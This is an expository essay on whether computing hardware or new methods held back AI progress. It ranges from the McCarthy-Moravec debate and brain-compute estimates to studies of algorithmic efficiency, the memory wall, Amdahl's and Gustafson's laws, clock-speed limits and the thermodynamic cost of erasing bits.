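McCarthy said it was false that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and he suggested testing the claim on a single picture. On Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model, the KL-10, would need less than nine hours. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on one picture, though very slowly.

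I think this is the best argument in the exchange, since a slow computer running the right program gets the same answer as a fast one. Moravec had estimated how many operations the brain performs on a picture, but he hadn't identified them. He could fairly have complained about memory, because a million points at 8 bits each would have filled most of the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits. But a program can keep part of its data on disk, though it then runs more slowly.

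Image recognition now lets us quantify both positions. AlexNet, the 2012 network, does about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to classify a photograph. At a million operations a second, a generous estimate for the PDP-10, that would take 23 minutes, though the network's 60 million adjustable numbers would have had to be stored on disks. The researchers trained the network by going through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. Training on a photograph takes roughly three times as much work as classifying it, so at the same speed the training would have taken about 14,000 years.

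So a computer of 1976 could have run a program that recognises a thousand kinds of object, which is far less than human vision can do but much more than any program could do at the time. McCarthy was right about that. But nobody could have found the program by this method on those computers, and Moravec was right that lack of power was distorting the research.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later added a historical argument. He recounted that general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed near one MIPS because AI researchers used the progress to get cheaper machines and more of them. That speed required a machine costing a few million dollars in the 1960s, a $100,000 VAX in the early 1980s, a $10,000 Sun workstation by the mid-1980s, and a $1,000 personal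 computer in 1990.

The largest scientific computers of the late 1970s were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 but cost around 10 million dollars, according to Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). AI laboratories had lost much of their funding by then. Many researchers also believed that they didn't need faster computers. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled a common opinion in the laboratories that readily available computers could match any human skill with the right program. This was easier to believe for people who worked on reasoning and games than for those who worked on vision, where one picture could fill a computer's memory.

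Companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved throughout the decades when most of AI was stuck. This suggests that hardware mattered. But chess programmers had also known since Shannon's paper roughly what program to write, so extra speed quickly improved their programs.

After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Some old problems then became much easier. Around 1980 the Stanford cart took five hours to cover 30 metres. A 1,000-MIPS computer could do the calculations for that trip in under half a minute. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at one MIPS it would have needed nearly five years.

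But methods improved in the same years, so it is hard to credit the hardware alone. Programs that read printed text at 10 MIPS used hand-designed detectors for letter shapes, while those that ran at over 100 MIPS could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 Moravec's own robotics group found ways to build three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation. AI researchers' computers also became about a hundred times faster in the first half of the 1990s, so for this problem a few good ideas sped up the work as much as the new hardware did.

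### From the brain to a graphics card

Moravec went on revising his estimate of how much computing a brain does. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described the changes himself.

| Date of estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10^12 | Switching in nerve cells and circuits | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | The retina, scaled up by number of nerve cells | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
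| 1990s | 10^14 | The retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Hans Moravec's 1976 essay was more optimistic than his later summary of that period. He wrote that in ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, which would put human equivalence within reach. His chart showed prices falling tenfold every five years, but he expected a hundredfold fall in the first five. In the mid-1980s, a million one-MIPS workstations would have cost about 10 billion dollars.

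The estimate of 10^14 starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 instructions per second.

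The estimate depends heavily on the choice to scale by volume. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million nerve cells and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by cell count would have given only 10^12. Moravec argued for volume because brain cells tend to be much larger than retinal ones, but he also called the extrapolation risky.

He checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. Its chess hardware was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Since nobody had measured that fraction, an estimate ten times higher or lower could have passed the same check.

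Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, has a peak speed of about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second, just over 10^14. It launched in January 2025 at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. According to the news site TechSpot, the average price has since risen to about $5,000. At its launch price, the card came close to Moravec's target about five years early, though it needs a computer to run it. It reaches its top speed only on highly parallel work. It also has 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec thought a brain holds.

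This is an impressive forecast about hardware. But nobody sells a program that makes the card equivalent to a human brain, so either 10^14 operations a second is too few, the memory is too small, or we still lack the right program.

McCarthy's claim about a billion times the computing power is easier to test now than in 1976. A billion PDP-10s would perform about 10^15 operations a second, which is the combined peak speed of ten such cards. The best-developed methods of 1976 were search and hand-written rules, and nobody has reached human-level intelligence by running them on modern hardware. The programs that came closer use methods that researchers developed or learned to use later.

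### Ideas that need fast computers

Richard Sutton (2019), a leading researcher on learning by trial and error, largely sided with Moravec in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually prove far more effective. In his view, researchers tend to build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps at first, but progress levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from people who scale up search or learning. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computing.

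Sutton's argument about which ideas to pursue doesn't imply that researchers can do without ideas. Search and learning are ideas, and people had to work out how to make them efficient. He says modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small detector all over a picture, so the network needn't learn to recognise a cat separately in every position. This technique uses human knowledge about pictures and saves a great deal of computing.

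In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long delay before the field accepted neural networks.

Hooker blames this delay largely on hardware, including the type of processor as well as total computing power. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that classified cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Software also mattered, because until the mid-1990s the field favoured programming languages designed for logic, which were awkward for neural networks.

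Hooker compares research to Tolstoy's happy families, which need many things to go right, while a family lacking any one of them is unhappy. If that's correct, asking whether hardware or ideas held AI back is partly a mistake, because a shortage of either could stop progress on its own. She acknowledges the difficulty that we can't rerun history with different hardware. Neural networks eventually succeeded, but an idea that never got suitable hardware may just look like a bad idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about chips optimised for transformers, the design behind most current language models.

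### Measuring the contribution of each

Researchers have recently tried to estimate how much of the progress in language models came from hardware and how much from ideas. The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A new method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the FLOPs counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed how 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 scored on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used in training. That amount grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

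Methods mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell about 50-fold. The model that used the least still needed about 2.5 × 10^21 floating-point operations, which would take 80 million years on a machine doing a million a second. Some of this drop may also depend on large models, since developers can train a small model on a large one's output.

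These results seem to support the hardware explanation, but the comparison starts in 2022, when nearly all language models were already transformers. It can't show how much the extra computing would have achieved without transformers.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked at the longer period from 2012 to 2023. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient over those years. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed without each. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at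 a time and carries forward a summary. When they added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to scale. When they trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. They extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that the move from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. Better ways of dividing the computing between a larger network and more text contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400-fold.

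The figure of 352 is far less certain than the small-scale results because the largest transformer tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, and the extrapolation covers models thousands of times larger. A small error in the trend would change the figure a lot, and a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, warns that changing some common assumptions could shift estimates of this kind almost tenfold.

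If the pattern is right, though, the contributions of hardware and ideas can't be neatly separated. The transformer would have brought only a modest improvement on a small computer, and without it, most of the money spent on a huge computer would have been wasted. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this to an extreme, with a model in which better methods improve AI only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, it makes no sense to ask what share of the progress came from methods, because progress requires both.

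Data further complicates the division between hardware and ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text brought a 12-fold improvement, and better model designs only 3.7-fold. They don't conclude that the design work was unimportant, because much of it made larger amounts of computing usable, for example by stopping big training runs from breaking down. Patel and Han also credit many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, but their experiments leave it out.

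### Necessary, but not sufficient

The methods that worked needed fast hardware. This doesn't establish the need premise, which requires that no method could have worked without it. McCarthy may still be right that some undiscovered program would give a PDP-10 human-level intelligence, and no number of failed attempts could rule that out. But the small-scale measurements are evidence against him. Eleven years of new methods cut the compute needed to train small language models by a factor of less than 100, and getting even a weak modern model onto a PDP-10 would require an efficiency gain of many millions of times.

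Besides hardware, researchers needed methods that could use it and, for language models, a great deal of text. So anyone who argues that AI will succeed because the hardware barrier fell must also show that the methods exist or that researchers are likely to find them.

Faster hardware makes researchers more likely to find new ideas, because they can test more of them. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, to researchers who can't test it at that scale. A critic who says that AI needs new ideas rather than bigger computers may therefore be right that it needs new ideas but wrong to dismiss the computers that help researchers find them.

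## Limits that come from how computers are built

Most of the extra computing power that neural networks needed came from chips that do many calculations at once. By then, processors that do one calculation after another had almost stopped getting faster, and often spent much of their time waiting for data. Critics who call digital machines too slow or too serial are often describing problems like these. Many of these problems come from how the parts of a computer are arranged, but rearranging them tends to have its own drawbacks and doesn't help with some kinds of work.

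### One word at a time

John Backus, who led the IBM group that created Fortran, an early and successful programming language, described the ordinary computer in his *1977 ACM Turing Award Lecture* as a processor, a memory and a tube between them that carries one word, such as a single number, at a time. He called the tube the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician whose 1940s design nearly all computers still followed.

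To add up an invoice, a simple machine that keeps everything in its store has to fetch the price, the quantity and the running total for each item, then send the new total back. That makes four trips between the store and the processor for one multiplication and one addition. An invoice with 1,000 items takes 4,000 trips, and the processor also has to fetch its instructions and work out where each number is. Backus complained that a large part of the traffic was addresses rather than useful data.

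He thought the bottleneck affected programmers too, because they had to plan this traffic word by word instead of thinking about the whole task. He proposed languages in which a programmer could tell the machine to pair each price with its quantity, multiply every pair and add the results. Such a program doesn't specify the order of the multiplications, so a machine with 1,000 processors could do them all at once.

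McCarthy replied in *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978) that the new style of programming would not remove the bottleneck by itself. He said that parallel hardware would remove it, and that people could program such hardware in either style.

Some researchers wanted to get rid of the tube. *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982) described a machine that Gyula Mago was designing at the University of North Carolina, with up to a million small cells arranged in a tree. Each cell at the bottom both stores and processes data. To divide every number in a list by the sum of their squares, each bottom cell squares its own number, the cells above add the squares on the way up, and the total travels back down so that every bottom cell can do its own division. No number has to pass through a central processor. Mago calculated that such a machine might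 perform several billion instructions a second in some applications, but designs of this kind never displaced the ordinary computer.

### The memory wall

The connection between the processor and memory also has a delay. Computers keep most of their data in DRAM, a cheap and compact type of memory that has improved much more slowly than processors have. Designers therefore add a cache to the processor chip, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The processor can continue almost immediately if the data it needs is in the cache, but otherwise it has to wait for the DRAM.

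Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, argued that caches would not be enough. They started from the formula for the average time to get a piece of data:

average time = p × (cache time) + (1 − p) × (DRAM time)

Here p is the share of requests that the cache can answer. Wulf and McKee measured time in processor cycles and assumed that the cache always answers in one cycle. In most programs, at least a fifth of the instructions refer to memory. So once the average request takes more than five cycles, a point they called the wall, the memory can't keep up and a faster processor won't finish the program any sooner.

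They assumed that the cache fails once in every 100 requests, that DRAM was then four times slower than the cache, and that processors were getting 80 per cent faster each year while DRAM got 7 per cent faster. The gap would grow by a factor of 1.80 / 1.07, or about 1.68, every year. After ten years a failed request would take about 726 cycles, and the average request would take 0.99 + 7.26 = 8.25 cycles. Their figures were 1.52 cycles for 2000, 8.25 for 2005 and 98.8 for 2010, which put the wall less than a decade away.

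In the thirty years before Wulf and McKee wrote, people had repeatedly predicted an end to faster computers. Wulf and McKee noted that every prediction had failed because it depended on an assumption that later events overturned. For example, someone who didn't foresee integrated circuits had concluded that the speed of light would keep computers several orders of magnitude slower than they had since become. They wrote that their own prediction was "probably wrong too".

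Two of their assumptions were wrong. One was the fixed failure rate, which *The Memory Wall Fallacy* identifies as the main mistake. Even a perfect cache fails the first time a program uses a piece of data, but programs differ in how often that happens. If a program reads the same million numbers a thousand times, only one use in a thousand is a first use. Caches also grew from kilobytes to megabytes and gained levels, as HPCwire's *up against the memory wall* (2008) recounts.

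The other assumption was that processors would keep getting 80 per cent faster every year. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) puts the delay for reading DRAM at 10 to 100 nanoseconds. At 100 nanoseconds, a 4-gigahertz processor loses 400 cycles, whereas Wulf and McKee's figures imply a loss of nearly 10,000 by 2010. If one request in 100 fails, Wulf and McKee's formula gives an average of 4.99 cycles, almost exactly at the wall. Wulf and McKee were therefore roughly right about where the wall is, but processors approached it much more slowly than they expected.

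### Why AI chips wait for data

A cache helps when a program uses the same data again soon. A language model answering one person hardly does this. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses each of its parameters about once, and the parameters don't fit in a cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

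Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second and read 1,935 gigabytes a second from its memory, according to *PAPI* (2025). Two A100s could hold the model, with 70 gigabytes on each. For each token, a chip would need about 36 milliseconds to read its 70 gigabytes and about 0.22 milliseconds to do 70 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Its arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

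Batching reduces the waste because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for many people's answers. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, an A100 has to do about 161 operations for every byte it reads. One answer provides only one operation per byte, so the chip needs about 161 answers at once. If a smaller model guesses the next eight tokens of each answer and the large model checks all eight together, about 20 answers are enough. *PAPI*'s analysis fits this estimate. With eight guesses per answer, memory bandwidth still limited speed at 16 answers, but above 32 answers, arithmetic was the limit for most layers.

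The exception was attention, the part of the model that uses the text so far. The model keeps its stored results about that text in a key-value cache, and each person's text needs a separate one. The chip can't reuse data from one person's cache for another, so twice as many people means twice as much reading. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that even with the largest possible batches, the chip was idle for more than half of its cycles during attention because the data had not arrived.

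Long texts make this worse. Patel and Singh calculate that a model built like GPT-3 would need 618 gigabytes of key-value cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model itself. Designers responded by changing how models store these results. Meta's Llama 2 7B would need 68.7 gigabytes for a text of that length, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs only 17.2 because groups of its attention units share the same stored results. Programmers also reduced the traffic to and from memory. Attention compares every token with the others, which produces billions of intermediate results for a long text. *PackInfer* (2026) describes how a program called FlashAttention keeps these in the small memory on the chip instead of sending them out and fetching them back.

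Chip makers, meanwhile, widened the path between processor and memory. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips right beside the processor, with a thousand or more connections where Backus's computer had one. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack could deliver 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026, and Nvidia now puts eight stacks on a chip. But between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at one standard type of arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Nvidia's B200, two generations after the A100, can do about 2,250 trillion operations a second and read about 8,000 gigabytes a second. To run at full speed, it therefore has to do about 280 operations for each byte it reads, compared with 161 for the A100.

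Two companies, Groq and Cerebras, tried to do without DRAM by filling whole chips with the fast memory used in caches. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large for that memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM. But the idea is still useful for part of the work. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought Groq's technology for 20 billion dollars and has added a Groq chip without high-bandwidth memory to its latest AI system.

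Mago's idea of processing data where it is stored has also returned. Patel and Singh consider it the most promising near-term response to the memory wall. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, are less keen on putting processors inside the memory chips. Programmers would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, which Ma and Patterson have found too hard for large language models. They would rather put the processor on a separate chip very close to the memory, which allows pieces about a thousand times larger.

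Shorter distances would also save energy. According to the somewhat old figures that Patel and Singh use, fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation takes only a few. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers has cited the difficulty of moving data to argue that progress in AI hardware is close to its end.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Extra processors help only with work that they can divide among themselves. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point against people who thought that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would come from joining many together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, which he called housekeeping, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting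 for the one before. He thought that a special-purpose system might cut this share by half, but very probably not by two-thirds. Halving it would leave 20 per cent of the work sequential, and no number of processors could then make the program more than five times as fast. Amdahl put the maximum speedup at five to seven times.

His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name is easy to derive. Suppose a program takes an hour on one processor, and N processors can evenly divide a share p of that work. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The program now takes (1 − p) + p/N hours, and the speedup S is the old time divided by the new one:

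S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If p is 0.95 and there are 1,024 processors, the new time is 0.05 + 0.00093 = 0.05093 hours, and the speedup is 19.6. The processors finish the 57 minutes of shared work in a little over three seconds, but the sequential part still takes three minutes. Adding more processors can only shorten those three seconds, so the speedup can never exceed 20.

This made many people doubt that computers with large numbers of processors were worth building. After a 1985 conference, the scientist Alan Karp offered 100 dollars of his own money to anyone who could make a real scientific program run 200 times as fast on a general-purpose parallel computer.

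John Gustafson and two colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico won the money. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) pointed out that people who get a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem in less time. For example, they might simulate a flow of liquid on a finer grid. The parallel part of the work grows with the grid, while sequential jobs such as loading the program take about as long as before.

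Suppose a program runs for an hour on 1,024 processors and spends 5 per cent of that hour on sequential work. That is three minutes of sequential work and 57 minutes during which all the processors are busy. A single processor would need 3 + 57 × 1,024 = 58,371 minutes, or about 40 days, so the speedup is 58,371 / 60, or about 973. If s is the sequential share of the parallel run, the general formula is

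S = s + (1 − s) × N

The speedups of 20 and 973 differ because the 5 per cent refers to different things. It is a share of the time on one processor in Amdahl's law and of the time on the parallel machine in Gustafson's, a difference that *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* also points out. Three minutes out of 40 days is only about 0.005 per cent, and with that share Amdahl's formula gives 973 as well. Both formulas are correct. Amdahl's law gives how much sooner a fixed job will finish, while Gustafson's gives how much more work the machine can do in a fixed time, assuming that the sequential part doesn't grow with the problem.

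Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on 1,024 processors for simulations of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Nobody had timed the enlarged problems on one processor, because they wouldn't fit in its memory. The wave simulation needed 340 megabytes, and each processor had half a megabyte. In *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) measured how much time the processors lost to communication and waiting, and used this to calculate how long a single processor with enough memory would have taken.

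The Sandia team also ran problems of a fixed size, small enough for one processor, and got speedups of 502 to 637. These results fit Amdahl's law, although the NASA report *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) describes newspaper stories suggesting that the team had disproved it. The law predicts speedups of this size when only 0.06 to 0.1 per cent of the work is sequential, and the team had worked hard to make the share that small. But Amdahl's estimate of how much work is sequential was far too high for these programs.

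Language models face both situations. When a company serves more people at once, its workload grows as in Gustafson's case, and more chips let it do more work. One person waiting for a long answer has Amdahl's problem, because the model can't produce a token until it has produced the previous one. Ma and Patterson note that people wait longer when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. But working one token at a time is a feature of the usual design. Diffusion models produce a whole text at once and then improve it in several passes, which lets them do much more of their work in parallel.

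### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Amdahl was confident that single processors would keep improving, and his forecast held for almost forty years before it failed. By a rule of thumb of the time, doubling the hardware in one computer made it four times as fast. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory took 2.2 times the hardware and were only 1.8 times as fast. He admitted that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the next obstacle, but pointed out that they had always overcome earlier ones.

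A processor's clock sets how many steps its circuits take per second. Intel's 486 chip ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, about 150 times as fast. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times as fast as the Pentium 4.

The earlier increases had depended on Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. With each new generation, manufacturers made transistors about 0.7 times as long and as wide, so twice as many fitted in the same area. The table shows how each quantity changes from one generation to the next.

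| | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage stays, clock speeds up | Both stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

As long as the voltage fell, each generation brought twice as many transistors and a faster clock for the same power. In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to stay safely above that threshold. Lowering both makes more current leak through transistors that are supposed to be off, roughly ten times as much for every tenth of a volt. The insulation inside each transistor was also down to a few atoms thick, as Markov explains, and current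 leaked through that too.

Faster clocks now meant hotter chips. If power doubles with each generation, a 100-watt processor becomes a 3,200-watt one after five generations. Markov notes that an industry roadmap had forecast 10-gigahertz clocks for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. According to Hill and Marty's *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2017), a single processor in 2017 was about 20 times slower than if performance had kept doubling every 18 months from 2003.

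Manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Two cores at half the clock speed can do the same work as one at full speed if the work divides evenly. A slower clock also allows a lower voltage. If the voltage is 20 per cent lower, the two cores together use 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 times the power of the single core. Markov mentions circuits that use a hundredth of the energy at very low voltages, though they run slowly.

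Ordinary programs gained much less from extra cores than from faster clocks, because many of them are hard to divide. Hill and Marty give the example of Apple's MacBook Pro, which had two cores in 2006 and only four in 2017. They admit that in 2008 they underestimated another response, adding circuits for particular jobs. Markov cites special-purpose chips that decode video 500 times as efficiently as general-purpose ones. Such chips are expensive to design, and they often become useless when somebody invents a better method.

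Neural networks suited the new hardware unusually well because most of their multiplications can happen at the same time. A calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result has sped up only modestly since 2004, through improvements in single processors.

### Removing a limit, going round it and paying for it

When people say that engineers "overcame" a hardware limit, they can mean that engineers removed it or that they worked around it. Transistors removed the size and heat problems of valve computers for every program that anyone wanted to run. Manufacturers worked around the limit on clock speed with parallel chips, but nobody has removed it, and it still holds for work that can't be split into parallel tasks. Batching and smaller key-value caches likewise reduce the need to read from memory without making the memory faster.

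Companies can also compensate for a limit by spending more on hardware, as they are doing with memory. Ma and Patterson found that high-bandwidth memory became about 35 per cent more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory got cheaper over a similar period. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips took more than 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, and prices jumped again in early 2026. Epoch also estimates that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year. The bandwidth of a single memory stack has grown by only about a quarter a year, so most of the increase must come from buying more stacks.

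A limit that engineers have removed can't come back, but one they have worked around can return with a new kind of task, as it may if people want long chains of reasoning quickly. A limit that companies are spending money to offset can return when the money or the supply runs out. The barrier to faster clock speeds is still there after twenty years, so its history is poor evidence that engineers will remove the next one.

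Hardware limits are poor evidence that digital machines will fail. Because digital computers are universal, these limits affect only how long a task takes and what it costs. Processor clock speeds stalled around 2004, for example, but this didn't stop neural networks, which didn't need faster clocks.

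## Limits set by physics

Engineers worked around slow memory and stalled clock speeds by redesigning machines, but no design can avoid the laws of physics. Erasing information requires energy, signals can't travel faster than light, and a given amount of energy allows only a limited number of operations per second. An argument that AI will always fail can safely treat these limits as permanent, but it also needs evidence that machines would have to exceed them to do what people do.

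### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. When a machine sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, the bit no longer shows its earlier value. But the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference must survive somewhere. If it isn't in another part of the memory, it is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

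The limit therefore applies only to operations that lose information. AND loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs. NOT loses none, because its output reveals its input. Von Neumann was wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can do any computation with operations that lose no information. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which don't change. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. A machine built this way accumulates leftover bits, but it can copy out its answer and then run backwards to clear them. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for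 this kind of computing, which is called reversible computing.

Real machines would still use some energy. They make errors, and removing each one takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. They also have to work slowly to limit energy loss. A circuit that takes ten times as long to charge a wire loses roughly a tenth as much energy. Several results cited in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) suggest that the energy used in ordinary erasure similarly rises in proportion to its speed. In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) found that a physical network can settle into its answer without using energy, but only if it settles extremely slowly. Its memory still unavoidably uses energy.

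Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvins takes a seventy-fifth as much energy as at 300, but even an ideal refrigerator uses 74 times that smaller amount to pump the heat into a room at 300 kelvins, so the total is the same.

Vaire, a British startup, is trying to sell reversible chips. In May 2025 it claimed its technology could halve the electricity many computations need, though Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified this. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, a Vaire test chip called Ice River used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. These savings are modest compared with the gap between ordinary chips and Landauer's limit.

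### How far a current chip is from the limit

NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026. Dividing the power by the number of operations per second gives the energy per operation. The last column compares this with the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

| Length of the numbers | Operations per second | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
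|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^-13 | 220 million |
| 8 bits | 7 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| 4 bits | 1.4 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^-14 | 25 million |

These are the manufacturer's peak speeds, and real programs run slower. But the last column exaggerates the gap, because an arithmetic operation erases many bits. A rough research note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), points out that an 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. By that count, Rubin uses about 5 million times the minimum.

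An actual multiplying circuit erases far more than 10 bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an economical 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. Doubling the length of the numbers roughly quadruples the work, so about 120 transistors would switch in an 8-bit multiplier. If each of them erases one bit, Rubin uses about 400,000 times the minimum energy. Control circuits and designs in which more transistors switch could raise the count a hundredfold, which would reduce the gap to about 4,000 times.

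*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a similar range, 10^3 to 10^6, for a single switch. It also claims that AI hardware is 10^19 to 10^20 times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. At its figure of 0.0005 watt-hours (1.8 joules) per token, an ideal machine would erase only about 6 to 60 bits to produce each token, and nobody knows how to run a language model with so few erasures.

### The room left in present technology

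Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which circuits represent a bit by the presence or absence of electric charge and usually throw the charge away as heat. Ho and colleagues tried to work out how efficient CMOS could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch, assumed to be between 30 and 3,000, and one wire is charged for each. Q is the energy per switch, from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. This is well above Landauer's limit because a transistor working close to that limit would make too many errors. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of each wire (12.5 to 190 nanometres), and V is the voltage (0.1 to 0.6 volts).

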